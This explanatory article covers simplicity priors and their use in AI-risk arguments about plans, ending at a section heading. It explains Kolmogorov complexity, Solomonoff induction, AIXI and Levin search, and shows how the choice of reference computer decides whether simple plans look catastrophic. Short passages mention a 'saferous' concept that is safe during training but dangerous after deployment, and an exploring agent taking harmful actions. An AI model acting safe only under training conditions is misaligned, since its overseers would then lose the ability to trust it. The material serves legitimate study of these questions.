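# Simplicity priors over programs and plans in arguments about AI

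## What a simplicity prior is

A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that gives more weight to things with shorter descriptions. Some arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) put such a prior on plans. What would an AI's plan be like if it were drawn at random from all the plans that reach some goal, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn? Do AI systems get their plans this way?

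In Bayesian statistics, a "prior" is the set of probabilities someone assigns before seeing the evidence. Nobody can learn from evidence without one. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give an example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, and a learner has seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit these observations, and 19^15 of them give each possible value at 0, so a learner who began by treating all functions as equally likely has learned nothing about the value at 0. Most people would guess 0, because "return the input" is a short rule, and a simplicity prior expresses that hunch as a probability.

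### Codes and the Kraft inequality

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it in a stated code. A code here is a rule for turning strings of 0s and 1s, called codewords, back into objects. For example, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, encode the numbers 1 to 4 as 0, 10, 110 and 111, so the sequence 1421 becomes 0111100. This code is prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split the string from left to right without separators.

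Short codewords are scarce in a prefix-free code. If 0 is a codeword, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all strings. By the Kraft inequality, a prefix-free code with codeword lengths l1, l2, ... exists if and only if the sum 2^-l1 + 2^-l2 + ... is at most 1. Coin tosses show why the sum cannot be larger. A run of fair tosses begins with a particular codeword of l bits with probability 2^-l. Since no codeword begins another, at most one of them can come up, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. In the example the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so the tosses always produce one of the four numbers, and the code also defines a probability distribution over them.

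Conversely, one can build a prefix-free code from any probability distribution by giving an object of probability q a codeword of log2(1/q) bits, rounded up. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can therefore read any prior as a preference for simplicity in some language.

Without the prefix-free condition, weights of 2^-L do not form a probability distribution. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so if each has weight 2^-L, every length adds 1 to the total, which grows without limit. Ray Solomonoff, the American researcher who first proposed a simplicity prior over programs, encountered this problem in a 1960 report. As Gács and Vitányi recount in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (2011), he made the total finite by multiplying the weight of each k-bit string by (1 − ε)^k for some small ε.

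That patch also shows that a prior can favour each short string over each longer one without making a typical draw short. If ε is 1/1000, any particular 10-bit string is more than 2^680 times as probable as any particular 690-bit string. Yet about half of all draws are longer than 690 bits, because there are so many more long strings. The combined probability of all the strings of each length determines how long a typical draw is.

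A prefix-free code needs no such correction, since the Kraft inequality already keeps the total weight at or below 1. How much weight falls on long strings depends on the code. Grünwald and Vitányi describe one that writes an n-bit string as n ones, a zero, and then the string itself, which uses 2n + 1 bits. All the n-bit strings together weigh 2^-(n+1), and the average draw is one bit long. They then encode only the string's length this way, followed by the string itself, which reduces the total to roughly n + 2 log2 n + 1 bits. Now the n-bit strings together weigh about 1/(2n²). Around half the draws are still a single bit long, but long strings have enough weight to make the average length infinite. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proved that the most general simplicity prior, the universal prior defined below, also has an infinite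 average program length. This result is compatible with a quite short median.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

A code built for one purpose captures only the regularities its designer had in mind. Using computer programs as descriptions makes it possible to capture every regularity that a machine could exploit. Let U be a universal computer, meaning one that can run any other computer's programs once it has an interpreter for them, and let the programs it accepts form a prefix-free set. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x and halt. A string of a million ones and the first million binary digits of π both have a low K, because short programs can print them. Most strings can't be compressed much. By the Kraft inequality, at most 2^k objects can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so at most one n-bit string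 in 1,024 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

Conditional complexity, K(x given y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as an extra input. The length of y isn't counted, so a useful y can make the program much shorter. Ebtekar and colleagues list some ways to specify the text of *Hamlet*: the full text, a compressed file for a reader who has the software to unpack it, a one-line download command for a reader with an internet connection, and the title for a reader who knows the play by heart.

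K depends on the choice of U, but only up to an additive constant. Gács (2021) proves this result, the invariance theorem, in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*. For any other computer F there is a constant c such that, for every object, the shortest description on U is at most c bits longer than the shortest description on F. This holds because U can run any program for F with an interpreter for F added at the front, and c is the length of that interpreter. However, a constant number of bits corresponds to a constant factor in probability, so a 100-bit interpreter corresponds to a factor of up to 2^100. A long enough sequence of data outweighs this factor, but it could easily decide a comparison between two short plans.

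If U is fed the results of fair coin tosses as its program, the chance that it outputs x and halts is the universal prior, m(x). This equals the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that output x, where |p| is the length of p in bits. Over all x these chances add up to less than 1, because some random programs never halt. The coding theorem, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out in both plain and conditional form, shows that m(x) is always within a constant factor of 2^-K(x), the contribution of the shortest program, even though the sum includes endlessly many longer ones.

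Half of the theorem is obvious, since the shortest program alone contributes 2^-K(x). The surprising half is that an object with very many long programs must also have a short one. Suppose that 2^20 different 100-bit programs all output x. Their combined weight is 2^-80, the same as that of a single 80-bit program, so by the theorem x has a program of about 80 bits, up to the constant. This is because m, like any distribution, has a matching prefix-free code, in which x gets a codeword of about log2(1/m(x)) bits. One fixed decoder works for every codeword, so the decoder plus x's codeword is itself a program for x. In practice, the simplest explanation and the explanations with the most weight behind them therefore give nearly the same answer.

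Several people reached these ideas by different routes. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff wanted prior probabilities for predicting sequences, and complexity was a by-product. Andrei Kolmogorov independently found complexity and the invariance theorem while looking for a measure of the information and randomness in a single object. Gregory Chaitin was a third independent inventor. Leonid Levin gave the universal prior its modern form, and *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) also credits him with the coding theorem.

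### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method of prediction is ordinary Bayesian reasoning with this prior. In *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006), the hypotheses are all the computable processes that might be generating the data, including those that involve chance. Each process ν starts with weight 2^-K(ν). Every new observation multiplies each process's weight by the probability that the process gave to that observation. The prediction for the next symbol is the weighted average of the processes' predictions. Equivalently, let M(x) be the chance that a universal computer running on random coin tosses produces output that begins with x. The predicted probability that y follows x is then M(xy)/M(x).

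As a toy example, suppose the data so far are 01010101 and we consider only two programs that output them, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Their prior weights are 2^-10 and 2^-13, so the odds are 2^3, or 8 to 1, in favour of the shorter program. Both programs gave every observed bit a probability of 1, so the data have not changed these odds, and neither would more data on which the programs agree. Now suppose the 10-bit program keeps alternating, while the 13-bit program prints only ones from the ninth bit onward. The probability that the ninth bit is 0 is then 8/9. If it turns out to be 1, the shorter program is ruled out despite its higher prior weight.

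When programs make probabilistic predictions, the odds shift gradually. If the 10-bit program had given the observed ninth bit a probability of 1/16 and the longer program had given it a probability of 1, the odds would go from 8 to 1 in favour of the 10-bit program to 2 to 1 against it.

The method's expected total error is bounded, even over an infinite sequence. In Hutter's version of the theorem, if the true process is μ, the expected squared errors of the predictions add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 693. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence in which every even-numbered bit is a binary digit of π and every odd-numbered bit is random. The method isn't given this pattern in advance, but its predictions approach certainty on the digits of π and settle at 1/2 on the random bits.

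### Minimum description length

K, m and M are all uncomputable. One can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest that has output x so far. But a shorter program may still be running, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can tell whether it will ever stop. Anyone applying description length to real data therefore needs a computable substitute for K.

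The usual substitute is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Rissanen traced it to Solomonoff's work, although *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes the role of Kolmogorov complexity in its development as "mostly inspirational". In its simplest form it uses a two-part code. A sender first transmits a hypothesis, in a code that sender and receiver have agreed on, and then transmits the data in the code that suits the hypothesis. The best hypothesis is the one that makes the total shortest:

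total length = log2(1/prior probability of the hypothesis) + log2(1/probability of the data under the hypothesis).

If a coin lands heads in 900 of 1,000 tosses, listing the results one by one takes 1,000 bits. A two-part code first states the bias of 0.9, which takes about 10 bits, and then uses it to encode the tosses in about 469, for a total of about 479. A more elaborate hypothesis, such as a separate bias for each hour of the day, would reduce the total only if it shortened the second part by more than it lengthened the first. Minimising the total amounts to picking the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, so the two-part code keeps Solomonoff's trade-off between simplicity and fit but selects a single hypothesis instead of using a weighted mixture of them.

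A theorem supports the preference for short hypotheses. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) state it for rules without noise in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. Suppose the true rule has a description of L bits, and a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 examples, this gives an error below 1% with 99% confidence. The guarantee doesn't cover examples from other sources. Two rules can agree on all the training examples and disagree elsewhere, and the learner picks the shorter one even if it isn't the one people wanted. Yang and colleagues prove that a language model can learn to predict perfectly on complete worked solutions and still fail to solve one of their subproblems alone.

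Applying the principle to neural networks takes more work, because a network's parameter count greatly overstates how complex its behaviour is. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) start from a computable version of K that considers only programs within fixed limits on time and memory. This version falls towards K as the limits rise. They prove that Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have two-part codes whose shortest total length approaches the Kolmogorov ideal, up to a constant, as the network grows. They also tested a trainable objective of this kind on a small algorithmic task. The objective gave a good score to a compact, hand-built solution that generalised well, but standard training from random starting weights did not find such a solution.

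## Deciding what gets weighted: action lists, programs, policies or environments

A "simplicity prior over plans" could weight plans by the number of bits needed to list a plan's actions, to write a program that prints the list, to write a policy that picks each action in response to events, or to describe the environment in which the plan has to work. These counts rank plans differently, so a conclusion about typical short plans under one count may be false under another. People also put simplicity priors on an AI's goals and on the weights of neural networks, but those are not priors over plans.

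### Lists and programs

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how much the first two counts can differ. A stack of discs sits on the first of three pegs, in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get the whole stack onto the third peg, moving one disc at a time from the top of a peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 discs. Each move goes from one of three pegs to one of the other two, so there are six possible moves. Naming one takes log2(6), or about 2.58 bits, and the full list takes about 2.7 million bits.

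If each action comes from a set of A possible ones, a prior over action lists can take the form

P(a1 ... an) = ε(1 − ε)^n × A^-n.

The factor A^-n is the usual 2^-L, since each action in the list takes log2(A) bits. The other factor is the probability of stopping after exactly n actions, given a chance ε of stopping before each one. Like Solomonoff's correction, it keeps the total weight finite.

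A prior over programs gives the same list a weight of about

2^-K(a1 ... an).

A very short program can generate the Hanoi solution. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives the standard recursive procedure: move all the discs except the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, then move the others on top of it. The procedure calls itself to move the smaller stacks. In Python it takes 70 characters, including the number 20, or 560 bits at eight bits per character.

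An irregular list of 1,000 moves for some other puzzle takes about 2,585 bits to write out, so the prior over lists gives it vastly more probability than the million-move Hanoi solution. But no program much shorter than that can print the list, so the prior over programs favours the Hanoi solution by a factor of about 2^2,000.

A prior based on program length also only weakly penalizes wasted moves. Adding 44 characters of Python makes the player first move the smallest disc back and forth a billion times. This makes the plan about 1,900 times as long, but adds only 352 bits to the program, compared with about 5 billion bits to the action list.

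### When a long plan has a short description

Few long plans have short programs. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2014) covers planning problems in which true-or-false variables describe the current state and each action has preconditions and effects. A problem with n variables can have 2^n states, so even its shortest plan can be exponentially longer than the problem's description.

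Bäckström and Jonsson describe a problem in which the planner has to advance a binary counter from 0 to 2^n − 1. At every step, the planner can use either of two actions, which differ only in whether they set an extra variable to true or false. With 20 bits, every plan has 1,048,575 steps, as many as the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, and there are 2^1,048,575 plans. At most 2^1,000 of them can have descriptions of 1,000 bits or fewer. In general, Bäckström and Jonsson prove that for any polynomial limit on description length, the fraction of plans within the limit approaches zero as n grows.

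Irregular plans can have substantial total probability under a prior over programs, even though each one is extremely improbable, because there are so many of them. Suppose a c-bit instruction makes the computer read 1,048,575 more bits and use them to make the choices. Each resulting program weighs 2^-(c + 1,048,575), and there are 2^1,048,575 of them, so together they weigh 2^-c. A plan that makes the same choice every time needs its own instruction of c' bits and weighs about 2^-c'. Whether a draw is more likely to be regular or irregular therefore depends on the difference between c and c', which may be a few dozen bits, and not on the million free choices.

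In a trivial sense, every solvable problem has at least one plan with a short program. Bäckström and Jonsson observe that a problem's description, plus an algorithm that lists its plans, is a compact representation of all those plans. A program that stops at the first plan listed describes that plan in about as many bits as the problem itself. So "search until you find something that works" is always among the short programs, and K does not count how long the search takes.

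A more useful description would let someone read off the actions quickly. Such descriptions exist for the Tower of Hanoi and a few special classes of problem. Their plans compress into macros, which are named sequences of actions that can contain other macros. With a compact macro plan, one can quickly look up the 500,000th action without working through the earlier ones.

Plans cannot in general be given short descriptions that allow quick access to any chosen action, unless some widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong. Bäckström and Jonsson turn a logical formula into a planning problem whose first action depends on whether some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. An algorithm that could quickly produce the first action of a plan for any solvable problem would therefore decide an NP-complete question, and P would equal NP. Even if each problem could have its own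 specially made description, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, would collapse if every solvable problem had a plan with a polynomial-size description that gave such access.

They leave open whether every solvable problem has a plan with a short description that quickly produces the actions in order. But they show that this property alone means little, because when every action can be undone, a short program can keep producing actions on time by doing and undoing a pointless one while a slow planner works out the next useful step.

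### Policies

A policy can be shorter than any program for the list of actions it produces, because it can use information from its surroundings. Suppose a door has a random 100-digit code, which is written on a note beside it. A list of keypresses has to contain the code, which takes about 332 bits, and so does a program that prints the list, but the policy "type the code on the note" does not. A prior that gives each policy π the weight 2^-K(π) therefore favours plans that rely on looking things up, while priors over action lists or the programs that print them do not.

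A policy, on the other hand, has to cover situations that the list never reaches. The 20-disc tower has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, legal arrangements, and a table with one move for each would take about 9 billion bits. A rule can be much shorter. For an even number of discs, the player can move the smallest disc every other turn, from the first peg to the second, to the third, and back to the first. On the other turns, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

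In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models carry out a policy like this. For each move, the model received a strategy for even numbers of discs, the current arrangement and the previous move. The system sampled several answers per move and accepted one only once it was three votes ahead. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Without voting, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move would have made the chance of a perfect run about 2^-1,500. Unreliable execution can therefore make long plans less likely to succeed, even when no prior penalises their length.

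A short rule that covers every situation is not always available. Bäckström and Jonsson cite an earlier proof that reactive plans, which specify an action for each state, cannot in general be compact, fast and correct at once.

One can also weight a policy together with its world. *The Algorithmic Regulator* treats a world W and a controller R as a single program, whose length is about

K(W, R) = K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R),

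where M(W:R) is the number of bits that the two descriptions share. If the world takes 1,000 bits, the controller takes 400 and they share 300, the pair takes 1,100. A 400-bit controller that contains a model of its world therefore gets more weight than a 400-bit controller that doesn't. The paper's main theorem concerns a controller that makes the world's output Δ bits simpler than it would be with the controller switched off. Given the output, any particular pair has a probability of at most a constant times 2^(M(W:R) − Δ). This bounds each pair separately, so it doesn't by itself rule out that many pairs with little shared information have substantial weight together.

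### AIXI: a prior over environments

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines its simplest version in one line. In each cycle the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. In cycle k of a lifetime of m cycles, it chooses

a_k = arg max(a_k) Σ(o_k, r_k) ... max(a_m) Σ(o_m, r_m) [r_k + ... + r_m] × Σ(q) 2^-ℓ(q).

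The last sum covers every program q that responds to the actions a_1 ... a_m with the observations and rewards o_1 r_1 ... o_m r_m, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. Each program q is a hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions. As in Solomonoff induction, the programs that fit AIXI's experience so far determine how probable each possible future is.
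2. AIXI adds up the rewards in each of these futures.
3. It works backwards from the last cycle, averaging over what the environment might do and taking the maximum over its own actions. This gives every available action a value, and AIXI takes the action with the highest one.

The simplicity prior covers environments only. AIXI chooses its actions by maximisation, so it has no prior that favours short plans.

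Suppose two programs remain, of 1,000 and 1,003 bits, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter. AIXI can press a button, which ends the game with a reward of 1 under either program, or it can solve a 20-disc tower. Solving the tower gives a reward of 10 under the longer program and nothing under the shorter. The expected reward for the tower is therefore 10/9, so AIXI starts on the million moves. If the reward for the tower were 8, AIXI would press the button. The calculation doesn't use the length of the move list (2.7 million bits) or of the Python program (560 bits).

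Some versions of AIXI multiply a reward n steps away by γ^n, for some γ below 1. This favours quick plans by making late rewards less valuable. It doesn't make long plans less probable.

The prior over environments has one indirect consequence for plans. If a single deterministic program q has all the weight, an exhaustive planner could compute AIXI's actions from q, so K of the action list is at most ℓ(q) plus the bits needed to specify the planner and the lifetime. In a simple environment, the best plan therefore has a short program, however many actions it contains. The worst plan also has a short program, since a program that minimises reward is about as short as one that maximises it.

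Other models of ideal agents weight different objects. For example, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) has a prior over "return predictors", which forecast its future reward without modelling the environment.

### Self-AIXI: adding a prior over policies

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent that also has a prior over policies. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's weighted mixture of environments, but it predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning it. It gives each policy π a prior weight ω(π), for which the paper recommends some form of simplicity prior. Given the history h, its prediction of its own next action is

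ζ(a given h) = Σ(π) ω(π given h) × π(a given h).

After each action, the agent raises the weights of the policies that gave that action a high probability. For each action it could take next, it calculates how much reward would follow if it took that action and then followed one of the policies, and averages the results using the weights of the policies and environments. It takes the action with the highest average.

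With this method, the simplicity of a policy can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent knows that pressing a button gives a reward of 1, but only on the first move, and that solving the tower gives 5. It considers two policies, a 10-bit one that presses the button and does nothing else, and a 13-bit one that solves the tower. AIXI compares 5 with 1 and starts on the tower. Self-AIXI assigns odds of 8 to 1 that it will go on to behave like the shorter policy, so it values the first tower move at only 5/9 and presses the button for 1.

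This result depends on the agent keeping its policy weights fixed while it considers an action. If the agent treated the first tower move as evidence that it was following the longer policy, the move's value would rise to 5. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this contrast as the difference between a causal and an evidential decision theorist.

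The prior over policies should matter less as the agent gains experience. Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the values Self-AIXI and AIXI achieve goes to zero over time. They assume that the class of policies includes Self-AIXI's own, and that Self-AIXI meets a further technical condition, which they conjecture but don't prove. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two. But long-run convergence doesn't help with a decision that the agent faces only once, like the button.

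*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead puts a single prior over whole "universes", which include the agent's own actions as well as its surroundings.

### Running time

All of these priors ignore how long a program takes to run, but a search for a plan has to account for it. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, accounts for both length and running time. As Schmidhuber describes it, the search starts with a time limit of T = 1. It runs each program q for up to P(q) × T steps, where P(q) is the program's prior probability, and tests the result. If no program solves the problem, it doubles T and tries again. When P(q) is 2^-ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, the search needs at most about 4t × 2^ℓ steps to find an ℓ-bit solution that takes t steps to run and test.

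Levin's complexity measure Kt expresses the same trade-off in bits:

Kt(x) = the minimum of ℓ(p) + log2 t(p) over all programs p that output x.

Schmidhuber's speed prior is a probability distribution over outputs that favors those produced by short, fast programs. In a common simplified form, each program p that outputs x adds 2^-ℓ(p)/t(p) to the weight of x, where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and t(p) is its running time. Doubling the running time therefore halves the program's contribution, as does adding one bit to its length. The original version counts length twice, so the contribution is roughly 2^-2ℓ(p)/t(p).

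The Tower of Hanoi again shows how much the choice of what to weight matters. In the 73-instruction language Schmidhuber used, the core of a solver for any number of discs is seven instructions long. If all instructions are equally likely, the core has a probability of (1/73)^7, or about 2^-43. The solver took 33 billion steps on 30 discs, so it would need about 2^25 steps on 20, which gives it a Kt score of 43 + 25 = 68.

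Suppose the same language also had a 30-bit program that tries every list of moves, shortest first, until one solves the puzzle. This program and the recursive one output the same list. A prior over programs favours the shorter program by 2^13 to 1, but that program would have to try up to about 2^2,700,000 lists. Its Kt score is therefore about 2.7 million, and no physical computer could run it to the end, so a search could find only the recursive program.

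Even a short, fast program can be hard to find. The 560-bit Python program runs in seconds, but search time grows with 2^ℓ, so finding it is infeasible. Schmidhuber's system could not solve more than three discs in a week on a personal computer, and he estimated that finding the seven-instruction solver would take several years. He then trained the system on an easier task that also called for recursion, printing n ones followed by n twos. After this training, it found a general Hanoi solver with ten instructions in about three days. The first three made the instructions from the easier task's solution more probable. The ten-instruction solver had a probability of about 2^-33, so it had a shorter description than the seven-instruction solver in the language as modified by training.

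*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that sets fixed limits on time and length instead of weighting them. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) applies Levin's idea directly to action sequences, searching them in order of length divided by the probability that a given policy assigns to them.

| Object weighted | Weight | Who uses it | What it favours |
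|---|---|---|---|
| List of n actions | ε(1 − ε)^n × A^-n | Searches that try short lists first | Plans with few actions |
| Program that prints the list | 2^-K(list) | Bäckström and Jonsson use K to measure plans, without a prior | Regular plans, however long |
| Policy π | 2^-K(π) | Catt and colleagues, in Self-AIXI | Short rules that make use of observations |
| Environment program q | 2^-ℓ(q) | Hutter, in AIXI | Simple environments, with no direct preference between plans |
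| World and controller together | 2^-K(W, R) | *The Algorithmic Regulator* | Controllers that share information with their world |
| Program p with running time t | 2^-ℓ(p)/t(p) | Levin search and, in simplified form, the speed prior | Programs that are both short and fast |

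## Choosing the language in which length is counted

The length of a program or plan in bits depends on the language used to write it, such as Python or Schmidhuber's set of 73 instructions. The invariance theorem limits the difference in length between any two universal computers to a constant number of bits, but that constant can determine the probability of a single event, such as sampling a catastrophic plan.

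If switching to a new computer makes the description of the true process 100 bits longer, the bound on Solomonoff induction's total squared error rises by about 69. Over a million predictions, that is less than 0.0001 each, because the data keep correcting the prior. Someone who draws one plan from a simplicity prior has no such stream of data. They may know only that the plan succeeds, which may do nothing to correct the prior.

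### A computer with a catastrophe built in

Given a universal computer U and a plan c that succeeds but is catastrophic, we can build a computer V that reads its program one bit at a time. If the first ten bits are all ones, V runs the rest of the program on U. As soon as V reads a zero among the first ten bits, it prints c and halts.

V is universal, because putting ten ones in front of any program for U makes it a program for V with the same output. No plan's shortest description is therefore more than ten bits longer on V than on U. But c needs only one bit on V, even if it needs 1,000 on U. If fair coin tosses choose the program's bits, the first ten are all ones with probability 1/1,024, so V prints c with probability at least 1,023/1,024.

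With n ones in place of ten, the probability is at least 1 − 2^-n, which the designer can bring as close to 1 as they like. Conditioning on success doesn't lower this probability, since c succeeds. The same method can make catastrophe arbitrarily improbable. If V has a harmless successful plan built in instead of c, all the catastrophic plans together have a probability of at most 1/1,023, given success. Only a built-in plan that fails makes no difference, because conditioning on success removes it and leaves the odds among the other plans as they were on U.

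V could also have a whole distribution built in. Every distribution is a simplicity prior under the code that matches it, and V could use that code for every program that doesn't start with ten ones. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a version of this for environments. Mixing a universal prior with any computable environment gives another universal prior, even if the original prior keeps only a small share of the weight. If one person believes that 90% of successful plans are harmless and another believes that 90% are catastrophic, each can find a universal computer on which typical simple plans fit their belief. The claim that simple plans tend to be dangerous therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the code.

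### Bad priors for agents

A bad choice of computer can do lasting damage to an agent, because the agent's actions determine what it observes. A predictor sees the next bit regardless of its guess, but AIXI never sees what would have followed an action it didn't take.

Leike and Hutter use the choice of language to construct a "dogmatic" prior, which makes AIXI follow almost any policy. They start with an ordinary universal mixture of environments, ξ, and any computable policy, π. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

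Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible value is 1, ε is 0.01, and AIXI expects a value of 0.3 from following π. Then ν has about 99% of the total weight. Deviating from π is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is below 0.01, and AIXI keeps following π. As long as it does, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no observation can change their relative weights.

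The policy can be poor. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, π might get only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior would follow π and do worse than random guessing, although an agent that maximized only its next reward would still predict well.

Leike and Hutter's "indifference" prior makes AIXI's choices arbitrary. Suppose AIXI has two possible actions and a lifetime of m steps. The computer that defines the prior reads m extra bits at the start of each program and flips AIXI's k-th action if the k-th bit is 1. Since the bits are random, the environment receives random actions whatever AIXI does, so every policy has the same expected reward.

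These results also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence that scores a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. With a suitable choice of the computer that defines the prior, a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI agent built for one computer can also score close to zero when the prior is defined by another.

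More exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent, BayesExp, has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Does a short description make a rule more credible?

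Philosophers have also questioned whether theorems about short descriptions, such as the one guaranteeing low error for short rules that fit the data, justify a preference for simplicity at all. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, Herrmann (2020) proves a very similar theorem that, read the same way, would justify a preference for complex rules.

The guarantee comes from considering few rules, and there are few short rules. Shalizi's *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* numbers all the possible rules and, given n examples, considers only those whose numbers are primes up to n. A rule with an error rate of at least 1% has at most a 0.99^1,000 chance, or about 0.00004, of fitting 1,000 independent examples. There are 168 primes below 1,000, so the chance that at least one such rule among those considered fits all the examples is at most about 0.7%. As n grows, most of the rules considered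 have very large numbers and need long programs, but the guarantee still holds.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend the usefulness of short rules. An algorithm can't prefer the most complex rules in an infinite class, because there are none. A learner who starts with short rules can also raise the length limit until it includes the true rule, while an arbitrary shortlist may leave that rule out. But they agree with Herrmann that none of this makes simple rules more likely to be true. They also accept that the choice of encoding determines which rules count as simple, and argue that it affects which are learnable.

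Ebtekar and colleagues adapt a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show how the choice of language could matter in AI training. Let E be some condition that holds throughout training but not after deployment, and let "saferous" mean "safe while E holds, dangerous otherwise". Every safe response in training is also saferous. "Safe" has the shorter description in English, but in a language where "saferous" is a basic word, "safe" has to be defined as "saferous while E holds, not saferous otherwise", which is longer. The training data fit both concepts equally well, so which one a simplicity prior favors depends on the language.

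Defenders of Solomonoff induction can answer that universal priors for different computers almost surely converge as data accumulate. But these priors are uncomputable, and computable approximations to them are not guaranteed to converge. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence. One such sequence starts with a 0 and continues at each step with whichever bit is less likely under the prior. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and the same evidence can then move their probabilities towards complete disagreement.

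Sterkenburg (2016) concludes in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that Solomonoff's method doesn't justify Occam's razor. He argues that the method's supposed preference for simplicity is really an assumption of "effectiveness", roughly that some algorithm can describe the process behind the data.

### Natural and existing languages

Nobody would choose V in good faith, so one reply is to allow only natural or existing languages. One argument about AI, for example, covers plans written "in any extant formal language". This excludes computers designed to produce a particular answer, but program lengths still differ a lot between existing languages. The Python program for the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi took 560 bits, while the core of Schmidhuber's solver took about 43. Much of the gap comes from counting eight bits for every Python character, which is itself a choice of encoding.

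A formal test of naturalness might require that each of two computers can run the other's programs with a short interpreter. If both interpreters are at most ten bits long, switching computers changes any plan's weight by at most a factor of 2^10. But one set of plans can gain that factor while another loses it, so the odds between them can change by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Odds of 1,000 to 1 against catastrophe could become 1,000 to 1 in favour.

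Some bad priors also pass the test. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, a computer with the dogmatic prior needs at most log2(1/ε) bits, rounded up, to run the original computer's programs, which is seven bits when ε is 0.01. The number of bits the original computer needs to run the dogmatic computer's programs depends on the complexity of π, so it can be small if π is simple. Someone also still has to choose the reference computer. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid this choice. He let universal computers simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over computers, but no such distribution exists.

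### Counting every description

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objects to measuring simplicity by the shortest program alone. Soares's *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* defines the complexity of a function f as

−log2 Σ(p) 2^-|p|,

where the sum covers every program p that computes f. Soares calls this a cross-entropy because it equals the surprise, in bits, of someone who expected a randomly generated program and got f.

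Summing the weights of all the remaining programs can favour a different prediction from the one the shortest program makes. Suppose that one 4-bit program predicts a 0, three 5-bit programs predict a 1, and the data have ruled out all other programs. The shortest program has a weight of 1/16, but the three that predict a 1 have a total weight of 3/32, so the probability of a 1 is 60%.

Soares's main reason for using the sum is that arbitrary choices shouldn't count as complexity. A program that draws a three-dimensional scene has to put the origin somewhere. Specifying where makes the program longer, but there is a similar program for every other place. The same can apply to plans. If a plan consists of ten errands that work equally well in any order, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, or about 2^22. Under a prior over action lists, "run all ten errands" is then about 22 bits simpler than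 any one order.

For programs with finite outputs, the coding theorem keeps this measure within a constant of K(x). Soares acknowledges this in a later note but argues that the constant can still matter, since a constant of ten bits would let a cluster of long programs outweigh the best short one by up to 1,024 to 1. For sequences that may continue forever, no constant bounds the gap between this measure and the length of the shortest program. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* also works directly with the probability that random code produces a hypothesis.

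Summing over programs makes the prior less sensitive to the details of individual programs, but it doesn't determine which language to use. On V, the catastrophic plan c has a complexity of less than 0.002 bits by Soares's measure.

### Measuring from an information vantage point

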